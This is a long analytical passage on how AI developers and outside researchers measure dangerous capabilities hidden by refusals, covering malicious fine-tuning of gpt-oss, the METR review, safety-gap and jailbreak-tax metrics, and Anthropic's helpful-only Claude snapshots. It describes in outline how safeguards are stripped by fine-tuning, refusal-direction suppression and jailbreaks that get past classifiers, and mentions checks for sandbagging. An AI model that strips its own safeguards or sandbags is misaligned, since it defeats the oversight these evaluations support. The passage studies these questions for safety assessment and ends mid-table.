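The main cybersecurity test used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or system to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, including high-school and college ones, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if the model would be expected to succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

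Training raised the professional score slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. It was also three points below o3's, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. On the harder test, the models had to chain several steps to attack five simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Without hints, every model scored 0% before and after training.

The original gpt-oss never refused any of these tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so the researchers did not use a helpful-only version of it for this comparison.

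Browsing had helped in biology but rarely helped with hacking. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, making mistakes with its tools, and giving up too early on approaches that were working, which had little to do with hacking itself. The researchers also trained it on successful solutions from a stronger model and, separately, had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised the score by more than four points.

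Simply trying again looked more promising. Wallace and colleagues fitted this equation to the professional challenges:

**share solved after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))**

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. A model that keeps making the same mistake has a lower α, and each extra attempt helps it less. The researchers estimated from the fit that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

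These scores are badly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across all major operating systems and browsers and had written working exploits without human guidance.

### Why the same training had such different effects

OpenAI classed all of these as tests of dangerous capabilities, but removing refusals raised the score by 62.5 points on one and barely changed the others. The effect was larger on tests the model refused more often. As with o1 and o3-mini, the label "misuse" didn't reliably predict how large the effect would be.

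This makes it hard to tell how much protection refusals give. Most of the biology tests are benign proxies that measure skills an attacker would need without asking for anything plainly harmful. Capture-the-flag challenges are similar, because people solve them for sport and for training. A model that solves a hacking puzzle may still refuse to break into a named hospital's network. Anti-refusal training could therefore be very valuable to a real attacker even though it adds nothing to the test score.

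When a model stops refusing, its score on a test of blatantly harmful questions can rise from 0% to 60% or 70%, which can be mistaken for a huge increase in knowledge. Gryphon Free Response is such a test, and its expert baseline of 20% is also low enough that every open model in the study easily exceeded it once jailbroken.

For open-weight models, the middle columns of the table may be more informative than the last one. A fairly unskilled attacker can download an uncensored version and connect it to a browser, but would struggle to assemble expert biology data and run reinforcement learning. On these tests, that attacker would already get most of what an attacker with a seven-figure budget gets.

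### AI research

OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left that out of the domain-specific training. They argued that gpt-oss was not close to the High level, at which a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. They also thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the model's skills as an agent much, because OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research problems.

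This was a judgement, and OpenAI published no experiment to test it. OpenAI did run the self-improvement tests on the anti-refusal version, according to an appendix to the paper. But the model card's discussion of the results doesn't distinguish that version from the released one, so readers can't tell from it whether removing refusals changed the results. The card's main findings are that o3 and o4-mini still outperformed gpt-oss, and that gpt-oss came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing OpenAI's own code changes.

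The cybersecurity results are the best evidence that training for research skill couldn't have raised the scores much. Both fields require a model to work for a long time with tools, and after practicing on 264 cybersecurity challenges, gpt-oss still managed its time poorly and gave up too soon. It would be a little surprising if a similar amount of practice on research problems had fixed these weaknesses.

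There are also reasons to expect some gain. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9% at its lowest reasoning setting and 62.4% at its highest, so the scores were clearly sensitive to general elicitation. PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce recent AI papers from scratch, gives credit for thousands of small steps, so training could raise the score without the model ever completing a paper. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds, which track progress and assign tasks to other agents, have improved results elsewhere.

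A modest gain seems most likely, but it's hard to be confident because OpenAI didn't report running the experiment. The published biology scores reflect domain-specific training, unlike those for AI research.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI agents that hack software, to review the method. Between them they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

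METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, but METR's table shows eight, probably because METR considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed. In its review, METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also had the right to approve what METR published about the review.

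One of METR's urgent requests was for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, with a breakdown of which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded by including the anti-refusal-only version in several of its charts. Without that version, readers would have seen the Gryphon score rise from 0% to 71.5% and could easily have concluded that the biology training had made a harmless model dangerous.

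METR also paid special attention to ProtocolQA. When OpenAI tested o3, it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR inferred that this test might decide whether OpenAI rated a model as High. If so, removing refusals could hardly have changed the rating for gpt-oss, because gpt-oss didn't refuse ProtocolQA questions. Only extra skill could have changed it, and OpenAI's attempt to add that skill, which followed another of METR's recommendations, gained very little.

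A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying no other test gave the same signal.

A sensible attacker would put most questions to the best closed model and use an open model only for the ones it refused. The reviewer also recommended that OpenAI estimate how well this combination would do, but OpenAI declined. It replied that closed models don't refuse the benign proxy tests, apart from Gryphon Free Response, so the result wouldn't reveal much about real malicious tasks. This reply is fair, but it implies that most of the tests can't show how much an attacker gains from a model that never refuses.

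METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about thresholds. It had asked for clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally before the tests, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check whether the published scores justify the conclusion that gpt-oss is below High. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but still saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would look like a High risk in hindsight. Greenblatt thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

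### Comparison with o3 and with rival open models

OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on two comparisons. The first was with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. In the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing to approximate what an attacker could get from the public model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

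The fine-tuned gpt-oss almost matched this version of o3 on Gryphon Free Response (71.5% against 72.0%) but was well behind on ProtocolQA (28.2% against 39.2%) and TroubleshootingBench (25.7% against 32.2%). On tacit knowledge the two were about a point apart, with gpt-oss ahead in Wallace and colleagues' results and o3 ahead in the model card, perhaps because the card's results came from the release version of gpt-oss.

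Neither model still refused harmful requests, so the comparison is mostly one of ability. If OpenAI was right that o3 was below High, the comparison is good evidence that gpt-oss was too. It's weaker evidence about what gpt-oss added to an attacker's options, because nobody outside OpenAI could download a helpful-only o3. Someone using the public version had to get past its safeguards while OpenAI monitored their use and could close their account.

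The second comparison, with open models that attackers could already download, addresses this better. OpenAI tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. It used jailbreaks to get around their refusals but did not fine-tune them, and it did not let them browse the web in its main tests.

On Gryphon Free Response, the three rivals scored between 67% and 77%, while gpt-oss with only its refusals removed scored 62.5%. This is the fairest comparison on that test because it deals with refusals on both sides and adds nothing else. But on TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the rivals' 17–18%. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but didn't substantially advance them.

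The unequal treatment makes OpenAI's conclusion safer, because malicious fine-tuning would probably have raised the rivals' scores too, so the study exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had over them. Because the rivals were not fine-tuned this way, the study gives no worst-case estimate for them.

Scores may not measure everything an attacker cares about. Mowshowitz pointed out that gpt-oss is much smaller and cheaper to run than its rivals, and Wallace and colleagues agree that ease of use and fine-tuning could matter. Both also worry that if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a test of marginal risk while the total danger keeps growing. OpenAI's use of an absolute limit as well as a relative one is a sensible response, though it would be more reassuring if the absolute limit were public.

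### Later tests of open models

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable tests. OpenAI hasn't always tested its own closed models as rigorously as gpt-oss either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the gpt-oss tests but said that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models that rigorously and then quietly dropped the commitment.

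Some open models now have few refusals to remove. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of them. Anti-refusal training would not raise its scores on them, just as it did not raise gpt-oss's scores in cybersecurity. The implications are much worse for GLM-5.2, because the model anyone can download already performs as a helpful-only model would on these tasks.

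Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorist use of the internet, has built a benchmark that compares how willing models are to help terrorists and how much practical help they give. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that a tester can observe uplift only when the guardrails have failed. Estimating that limit for an open model takes work like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

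## Outside estimates of what refusals hide

Most outside researchers don't have OpenAI's training system and rarely get a helpful-only checkpoint of a closed model. They have to use the public model's answers to estimate what refusals hide, or strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and test that.

### Harmless questions for ability, harmful ones for compliance

A model that refuses dangerous questions will often answer harmless ones about the same science. Bowen and colleagues relied on this in March 2025, when they tested four closed models on the WMDP-Chem multiple-choice questions. The models almost never refused these questions because they look harmless, so a public model's accuracy on them is a lower bound on its ability without refusals. The researchers then used the 39 unsafe open-ended versions to measure the compliance rate.

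Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 55% of the multiple-choice questions right and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, compared with 70–75% for o1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and the other three with 10–15%. The test had only 39 requests, so 10–15% is four to six requests, which is too few to rank those three models, but GPT-4o's result is much too high to be chance. All four models are long out of date.

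They still illustrate why Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish both scores. Suppose a regulator decides that 60% accuracy is too dangerous. The regulator couldn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o by accuracy alone, or from Claude and Gemini by compliance alone. With both scores, the regulator could conclude that GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, that o1 may be acceptable behind a company's interface, and that Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open weights. If the limit were 80%, all four models would pass, but GPT-4o's compliance would still be a warning about OpenAI's next, more capable model.

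For a single release decision, a company seems to need only one good argument for safety, either that its model can't do serious harm or that it reliably won't. But Bowen and colleagues argue that governments and companies also have to plan for later models, and that with only one of the figures they can't tell whether to spend more on securing weights or on improving refusals. A helpful-only version made specially for testing is also one more dangerous thing to steal. Bowen and colleagues accept this but think tight security can deal with it.

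Few companies published both figures at the time. OpenAI's o1 system card was the main exception. Google reported only on the safety-trained version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude for weapons risks but didn't report how often it refused, and Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was one vague sentence.

The method works only if models answer the harmless questions, and in cybersecurity some no longer do. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., November 2026) gave ten recent models 430 vulnerable programs and asked each model to find and explain a flaw, demonstrate it, and write a working exploit. Five of the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every request for a demonstration or an exploit, so their measured threat was zero. The three open-weight models succeeded on 59–64% of the risky tasks. Their higher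 scores don't mean they are better at hacking than Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench when OpenAI tested it.

The explanation tasks are the natural harmless measure of ability. Astra refused only five of them, but Opus 5.5 refused about half. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the requests it accepted, while the older Opus 4.8 succeeded on 60% of the safe requests it accepted, so Opus 5.5 is probably more capable. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these results how Opus 5.5 would have done on the requests it refused.

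Nearly all of these refusals (99.5% for the closed models) came from the companies' filters rather than the models, so an outsider testing these models through the public interface is mostly testing the filters.

A user can sometimes get something even when the model's attempt ends in a refusal. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra often worked for a long time before a filter stopped them, and in 12 cases they had already left a working demonstration or exploit. Scoring those refusals as zero slightly understates the danger.

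### Effective dangerous capability

With open weights, researchers can test the same model before and after removing its refusals. FAR.AI, a nonprofit where Bowen also worked, released software for this in July 2025. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. They estimated it with a version of the earlier compliance-times-ability formula:

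**effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × compliance rate on dangerous requests**

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the safeguards.

Accuracy is measured with the WMDP multiple-choice questions. The software records the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. Compliance is measured with 1,111 AI-written requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an AI grader judges whether the model complied.

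The released version of Llama-3.3-70B answered 82% of the biology knowledge questions correctly and complied with 18% of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability in biology was 0.82 × 0.18, or about 15%. After fine-tuning to remove refusals, accuracy was still 82% but compliance was 78%, which gives an effective dangerous capability of 64%. The safety gap is therefore 49 percentage points and comes entirely from the increase in compliance.

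The same calculation gives the following results for other model sizes, using the published biology figures. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% |
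| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 38% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 32% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 18% → 77% |

Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that the gap grows with model size. This is broadly right, although the Llama gap dips at 70B because that model already complied more often than the others. The Llama family's score after removal does rise steadily, from 33% to 68%.

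Greater knowledge accounts for only a little over half of that rise. The rest comes from fine-tuning, which made the larger models more compliant than the smallest one. But among the Qwen models, much of the growth occurred because the larger released models refused more, so fine-tuning had more refusals to remove. For the smallest Qwen, the attempt to remove refusals backfired and the gap was negative, perhaps because the training damaged such a small model.

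The size of the gap also depends on how well the removal works. Dombrowski and colleagues tried a second method on Llama-3.3-70B, suppressing the internal pattern associated with refusal. This raised compliance to 99% and effective dangerous capability to 81%, so the gap was 66 points instead of the 49 measured with the first method. A small measured gap could therefore mean that the tester removed the safeguards poorly.

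Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 conversations with only safe answers, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. This makes it harder to separate general elicitation from misuse-specific elicitation. Someone who fine-tunes an open model to be better at research may unintentionally remove many of its refusals, and its danger score would then rise both because it is more capable and because it refuses less.

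Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product is only a proxy, because it measures accuracy on benign questions. If models are less accurate on dangerous ones, the product overstates the danger. The multiple-choice format also inflates the score, since a model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would still score about 25% by chance.

Some evidence suggests that the overstatement is large. In an appendix to their March paper, Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the Llama models answered the 39 unsafe chemistry questions correctly. Their helpful-only Llama-3.1-70B got 64% on the multiple-choice questions and refused 8% of the open-ended ones, so the formula predicts about 59% correct, but the actual figure was 15%. For the other four models, the prediction was also two to four times the actual figure.

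A bigger problem for the formula is that removing refusals didn't reliably increase the number of correct answers, which rose for one model, stayed the same for another and fell for three. Bowen and colleagues had more confidence in the multiple-choice results, partly because their automatic grader was inconsistent. The set is also so small that each question is worth almost three points, and the fine-tuning may have made the answers worse. I'd use effective dangerous capability to compare a model before and after its refusals are removed, but it's a poor estimate of how much correct help an attacker would get.

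### What stripping costs in ability

Removing safeguards lowers scores on multiple-choice tests very little. Bowen and colleagues' helpful-only Llama models lost at most two points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and the three largest lost nothing. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing refusals changed the scores of five models by less than a point and lowered the sixth's by 2.1 points, which could be noise on a sample of 1,000 questions. OpenAI had also found that gpt-oss kept its general abilities after anti-refusal training.

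Removing safeguards can make written answers worse even when multiple-choice scores show no damage. Dombrowski and colleagues had an AI judge rate the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the rating of Llama-3.1-8B from 93% to 70%, but that of the 405B model only from 97% to 92%. Suppressing the internal refusal pattern had almost no effect on the ratings of most models. However, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, describes the rating as independent of truthfulness, so some of the loss may be in style rather than ability.

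The tester's choices also matter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove refusals from 21 small open-weight models, including five with defenses against tampering. They succeeded with every model while keeping the loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to at most 10% of the original score. They chose this limit themselves, so the result shows that refusals can be removed without a large loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

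Without the limit, looking only for the most harmful-seeming answers could give much worse results. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. A model like that may agree to everything but be of little use to an attacker. An evaluator who checked only its compliance rate would think the removal had gone well and underestimate what the original model could do. The damaged model would probably be bad at research too, because large losses on MMLU-Pro usually came with large losses in coding, mathematics and following instructions.

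Safeguards can themselves reduce a model's ability. One tamper-resistant version of Llama-3-8B scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. For a model like this, the released version's scores would understate how dangerous, and how useful for research, the model was before the safeguards were added.

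None of these studies tested whether models with their safeguards removed could still do AI research, so the models' good scores on general knowledge are only weak evidence that they can.

### Jailbroken models answer less well

Jailbreaks leave the weights alone, so one might expect them to leave ability alone as well. Often they don't. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named the loss and found a neat way to measure it. It's hard to grade bomb instructions, so they made Llama models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared their answers with those of the original models:

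**jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy**

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, which keeps failed jailbreaks from looking like lost ability.

The loss in accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 94% of grade-school mathematics problems right, and the worst jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely lowered its accuracy, and neither did fine-tuning the refusals away, so the loss came from particular jailbreaks and not from the training to refuse. How often a jailbreak worked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy on mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful.

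*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions that the models would normally answer. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. This newer evidence supersedes Nikolić and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones.

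Most of that 7.7% comes from a single test about planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four tests, the average loss was about 3.5%. Many jailbreaks give a model extra work before it can get to the question, and stronger models handle that work better. The loss was also generally larger on questions that need more reasoning, though Zhu and colleagues call this pattern only suggestive because they had five tests.

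A skilled attacker would face a smaller performance loss than the average over 28 jailbreaks suggests. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, and it got 92–100% of harmful test requests past Anthropic's classifiers on the three models that had them. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less dangerous.

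Results may differ on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues also gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 a set of open-ended biology research tasks, in which it used tools and delegated work to other agents. Because the model already complied, any drop in its score came from the jailbreak itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered this by 40% on average, to about 35%, with individual drops ranging from 2% to 76%. These results are preliminary, with only 30 tasks per jailbreak, and an attacker who spent longer adapting a jailbreak to this kind of work would probably lose less performance.

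A tester who relies on jailbreaks can therefore underestimate danger, because some jailbreak attempts fail and the successful ones may produce worse answers. The invented model from earlier succeeds at 60% of the tasks it attempts but attempts only 20% of the weapons-related ones. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to attempt 80% of them but cuts its success rate on those attempts by 40%, to 36%. Its weapons score is then 80% × 36%, or about 29%. That is above the released model's 12%, but less than half of the 60% that a helpful-only version with the same ability would get.

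On research tasks, the same jailbreak lowers the invented model's score. The model already attempts 99% of these tasks, so there are hardly any refusals to remove. If the jailbreak reduces its ability by 40%, its score falls from 59% to about 36%.

More generally, even a jailbreak that always works, when used on every task, raises the average score only if the model's original refusal rate is higher than the tax. The model would have to refuse more than 40% of the tasks if the tax is 40%, or more than 2% if it is 2%. A researcher could avoid the loss on other tasks by using the jailbreak only on requests the model had refused, but the answers to those requests could still be worse than a good helpful-only model's.

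## Anthropic's tests of helpful-only Claude models

Anthropic can make helpful-only versions of Claude, so it doesn't need jailbreaks to find out what Claude could do without its refusals. It tests these versions alongside ordinary ones and often publishes only the highest score. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but readers can't tell from that score how much difference the refusals made. Anthropic's main evidence on how much Claude helps with AI research comes from its own staff, who probably use a different version from the one in its biology trials.

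### Many snapshots, one score

A snapshot is a copy of a model saved during training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests on several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with broad safety training, and the final release candidate. In tests where the model had to work as an agent, Anthropic ran each snapshot several times.

Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others did better on cybersecurity or on autonomy, the category that includes Anthropic's tests of AI research. To be conservative, Anthropic counted every score that any snapshot achieved. Many of the dangerous-capability scores in the card therefore come from whichever snapshot did best, while most other results come from the final version.

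Taking the highest score across snapshots makes it less likely that refusals or one weak snapshot will hide a dangerous ability. But readers can't tell from that score alone how much the helpful-only and safety-trained snapshots differed. If the highest score on a biology test is 60%, the gap could be anything from zero to 60 points. OpenAI's chart of o1's terminal tasks had the same problem.

The highest score also tends to overstate a model's ability, because it is partly due to luck. If five equally capable snapshots are tested, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will on average be about 3.5 points above their true level. With ten snapshots, it will be about 4.6 points above. A new model could therefore appear slightly better than the last one just because Anthropic tested more snapshots of it. This error is small compared with a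 rise from 0% to 60% when refusals are removed, but it matters a lot for AI research, where the gap between o1's two versions on MLE-bench was only three points.

A set of highest scores may not describe any single model either. For example, a released version might score 12% on a weapons test and 59% on an AI research test, while a helpful-only version scores 60% and 55%, perhaps because its extra training changed more than its refusals. The published scores would be 60% and 59%, but neither version achieved both.

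Anthropic checked for refusals in its tests of dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of the check, which covered 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Refusal rates for each snapshot on each test would be more useful here because they would show directly how often each snapshot complied.

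The check was also meant to catch sandbagging by looking for mentions of it in the model's visible reasoning. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it there. Mowshowitz doubted that this would stay true, and thought the assumption might fail just when the danger became serious.

### Biology trials with people

Anthropic's methods are clearest for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score any snapshot achieved on each test. It also gave the models tools, let them reason at length, and rewrote its prompts after studying failures. The scores therefore reflect these elicitation methods as well as the removal of refusals.

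Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on one of these tests, which involves evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Refusals are unlikely to explain this, because Anthropic reported the best score from a set of snapshots that included a helpful-only one.

Trials with people take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic couldn't wait for the final model and instead used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It picked the snapshot based on automated test results and its staff's knowledge of the candidates. Anthropic concluded from the automated scores that this version was about as capable as the final model in the ways that mattered.

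That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was reaching the maximum score on many of its most objective tests. Two snapshots that both score near the maximum will look equally capable even if one has much better scientific judgment, which is what Anthropic most wanted to learn about from the trials.

In one trial, participants had to develop a laboratory protocol for a virus that is difficult to work with but already described in the scientific literature. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of this part of the card, the control group averaged 0.27 out of 1. The highest average, 0.68, was for "agentic Mythos Preview". This label suggests that the model worked largely by itself, so the difference of 0.41 probably doesn't measure how much the model helped a person.

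The number of critical failures in a plan better measures how much a model helps people. Plans by participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about 35% fewer than the 6.6 with Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical failures is still a bad plan. These averages don't show whether most participants improved or a few did much better than the rest.

Anthropic also asked people with biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios and had the scenarios assessed for feasibility. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working as an agent. But leading experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model strengthens abilities people already have but can't yet replace scarce expertise.

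Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. An attacker in 2026 can also use other companies' models, so the uplift over the best available alternative is probably smaller. People outside Anthropic normally can't get a helpful-only Claude, so the trials estimate what someone could do after stealing the model or fully defeating its safeguards. Another group using the public version would have shown how much of the uplift remains when the model refuses some requests.

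The best figures on group size come from a newer exercise, which Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Participants had 16 hours to produce their reports with the model's help. Thirteen in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model.

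Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If the teams used all 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But a weapons program would need more than speed, and no report from this exercise or its predecessors has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also still overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

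These figures are quite uncertain. With 16 people, 13 positive answers are compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 93%, and the real range is wider because people on the same team influence one another. The participants and graders were also guessing how the work would have gone without the model. A comparison group that did the same task without it would provide much better evidence. Teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, which probably caused some underestimate of how much the model could help.

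Anthropic calls the model in these results only Claude Mythos 5.2, so it is unclear whether the participants used a helpful-only snapshot. The choice of version may not have mattered much here. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and a rare-earth project doesn't sound like weapons work, so a safety-trained model with its biology classifiers off might have helped with either. The choice probably mattered a lot for the virus protocol in the Mythos Preview trial.

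Anthropic has come to depend more on exercises like this to judge the most serious biological risk, which is help with novel weapons. In an outside review of the biology assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that the newest automated test for this risk dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. Anthropic judged that none of its models had crossed the threshold, but in June it called this judgment much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that the "unsafeguarded" model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

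### Cybersecurity and models without classifiers

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted the best score from any snapshot, including for cybersecurity. Since then, its external safeguards have made cyber scores harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer of these safeguards.

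Mythos with its classifiers switched off isn't a helpful-only model, because it still has its safety training. The version of Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute tested in July 2026 with the cyber safeguards off also kept this training, so any refusal would have come from it. A score from such a test is closer to what a vetted customer can get than to the most the model could do for an attacker who had removed its refusals.

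Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without its external safeguards. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests less often. Refusal rates varied between models even without the production safeguards, so they must have depended at least partly on training.

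Opus 5.5 also matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber capability test Anthropic reported. The public version could hardly have done this on tests that involve writing exploits, since it refused every such request from Saebo and colleagues. Anthropic said it had temporarily made its filters stricter to protect against jailbreaks and was working to reduce false alarms. The stricter filters probably explain why Opus 5.5 also refused so many of Saebo and colleagues' harmless requests.

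Anthropic's tests of online influence campaigns better separate ability from refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of both the fully trained model and the helpful-only version. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign on its own. Opus 5 was therefore protected by both its refusals and its limited ability, and the refusals weren't hiding a dangerous ability.

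Anthropic again used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 to measure ability. This version was more capable than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated campaign, and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The comparison between models is useful because refusals shouldn't affect it much, but it can't show how safety training affected Opus 5.5's score.

### Measuring help with AI research

Like OpenAI, Anthropic classes AI research as a dangerous capability. It tested Opus 4.6 on a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified and two internal sets of research tasks. The first internal set included writing kernels (the low-level code that runs on AI chips), training a language model, forecasting time series and building a compiler. Anthropic also tracked how much the model sped up work inside the company.

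The threshold was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. Anthropic could easily rule this out for a model with low enough benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of employees and on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complicated tasks. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but described such assessments as more subjective than it would like.

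The staff very likely formed their opinions using safety-trained versions of the model, possibly including some earlier snapshots. Results in the card refer to the final version unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, and employees would have little reason to do everyday work with a helpful-only model. This matters for any comparison with the biology results, because any time the staff lost to refusals would already have lowered their estimates of how much the model helped.

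Anthropic used similar evidence for Mythos Preview. The model again did too well on many objective tests for the results to settle the question, so Anthropic looked at performance trends and asked internal users about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It found that capabilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up research. The biology trials in the same card used the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

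The following table shows the versions behind the main results.

| Evidence | Version | What Anthropic reported | Is the effect of refusals visible? |
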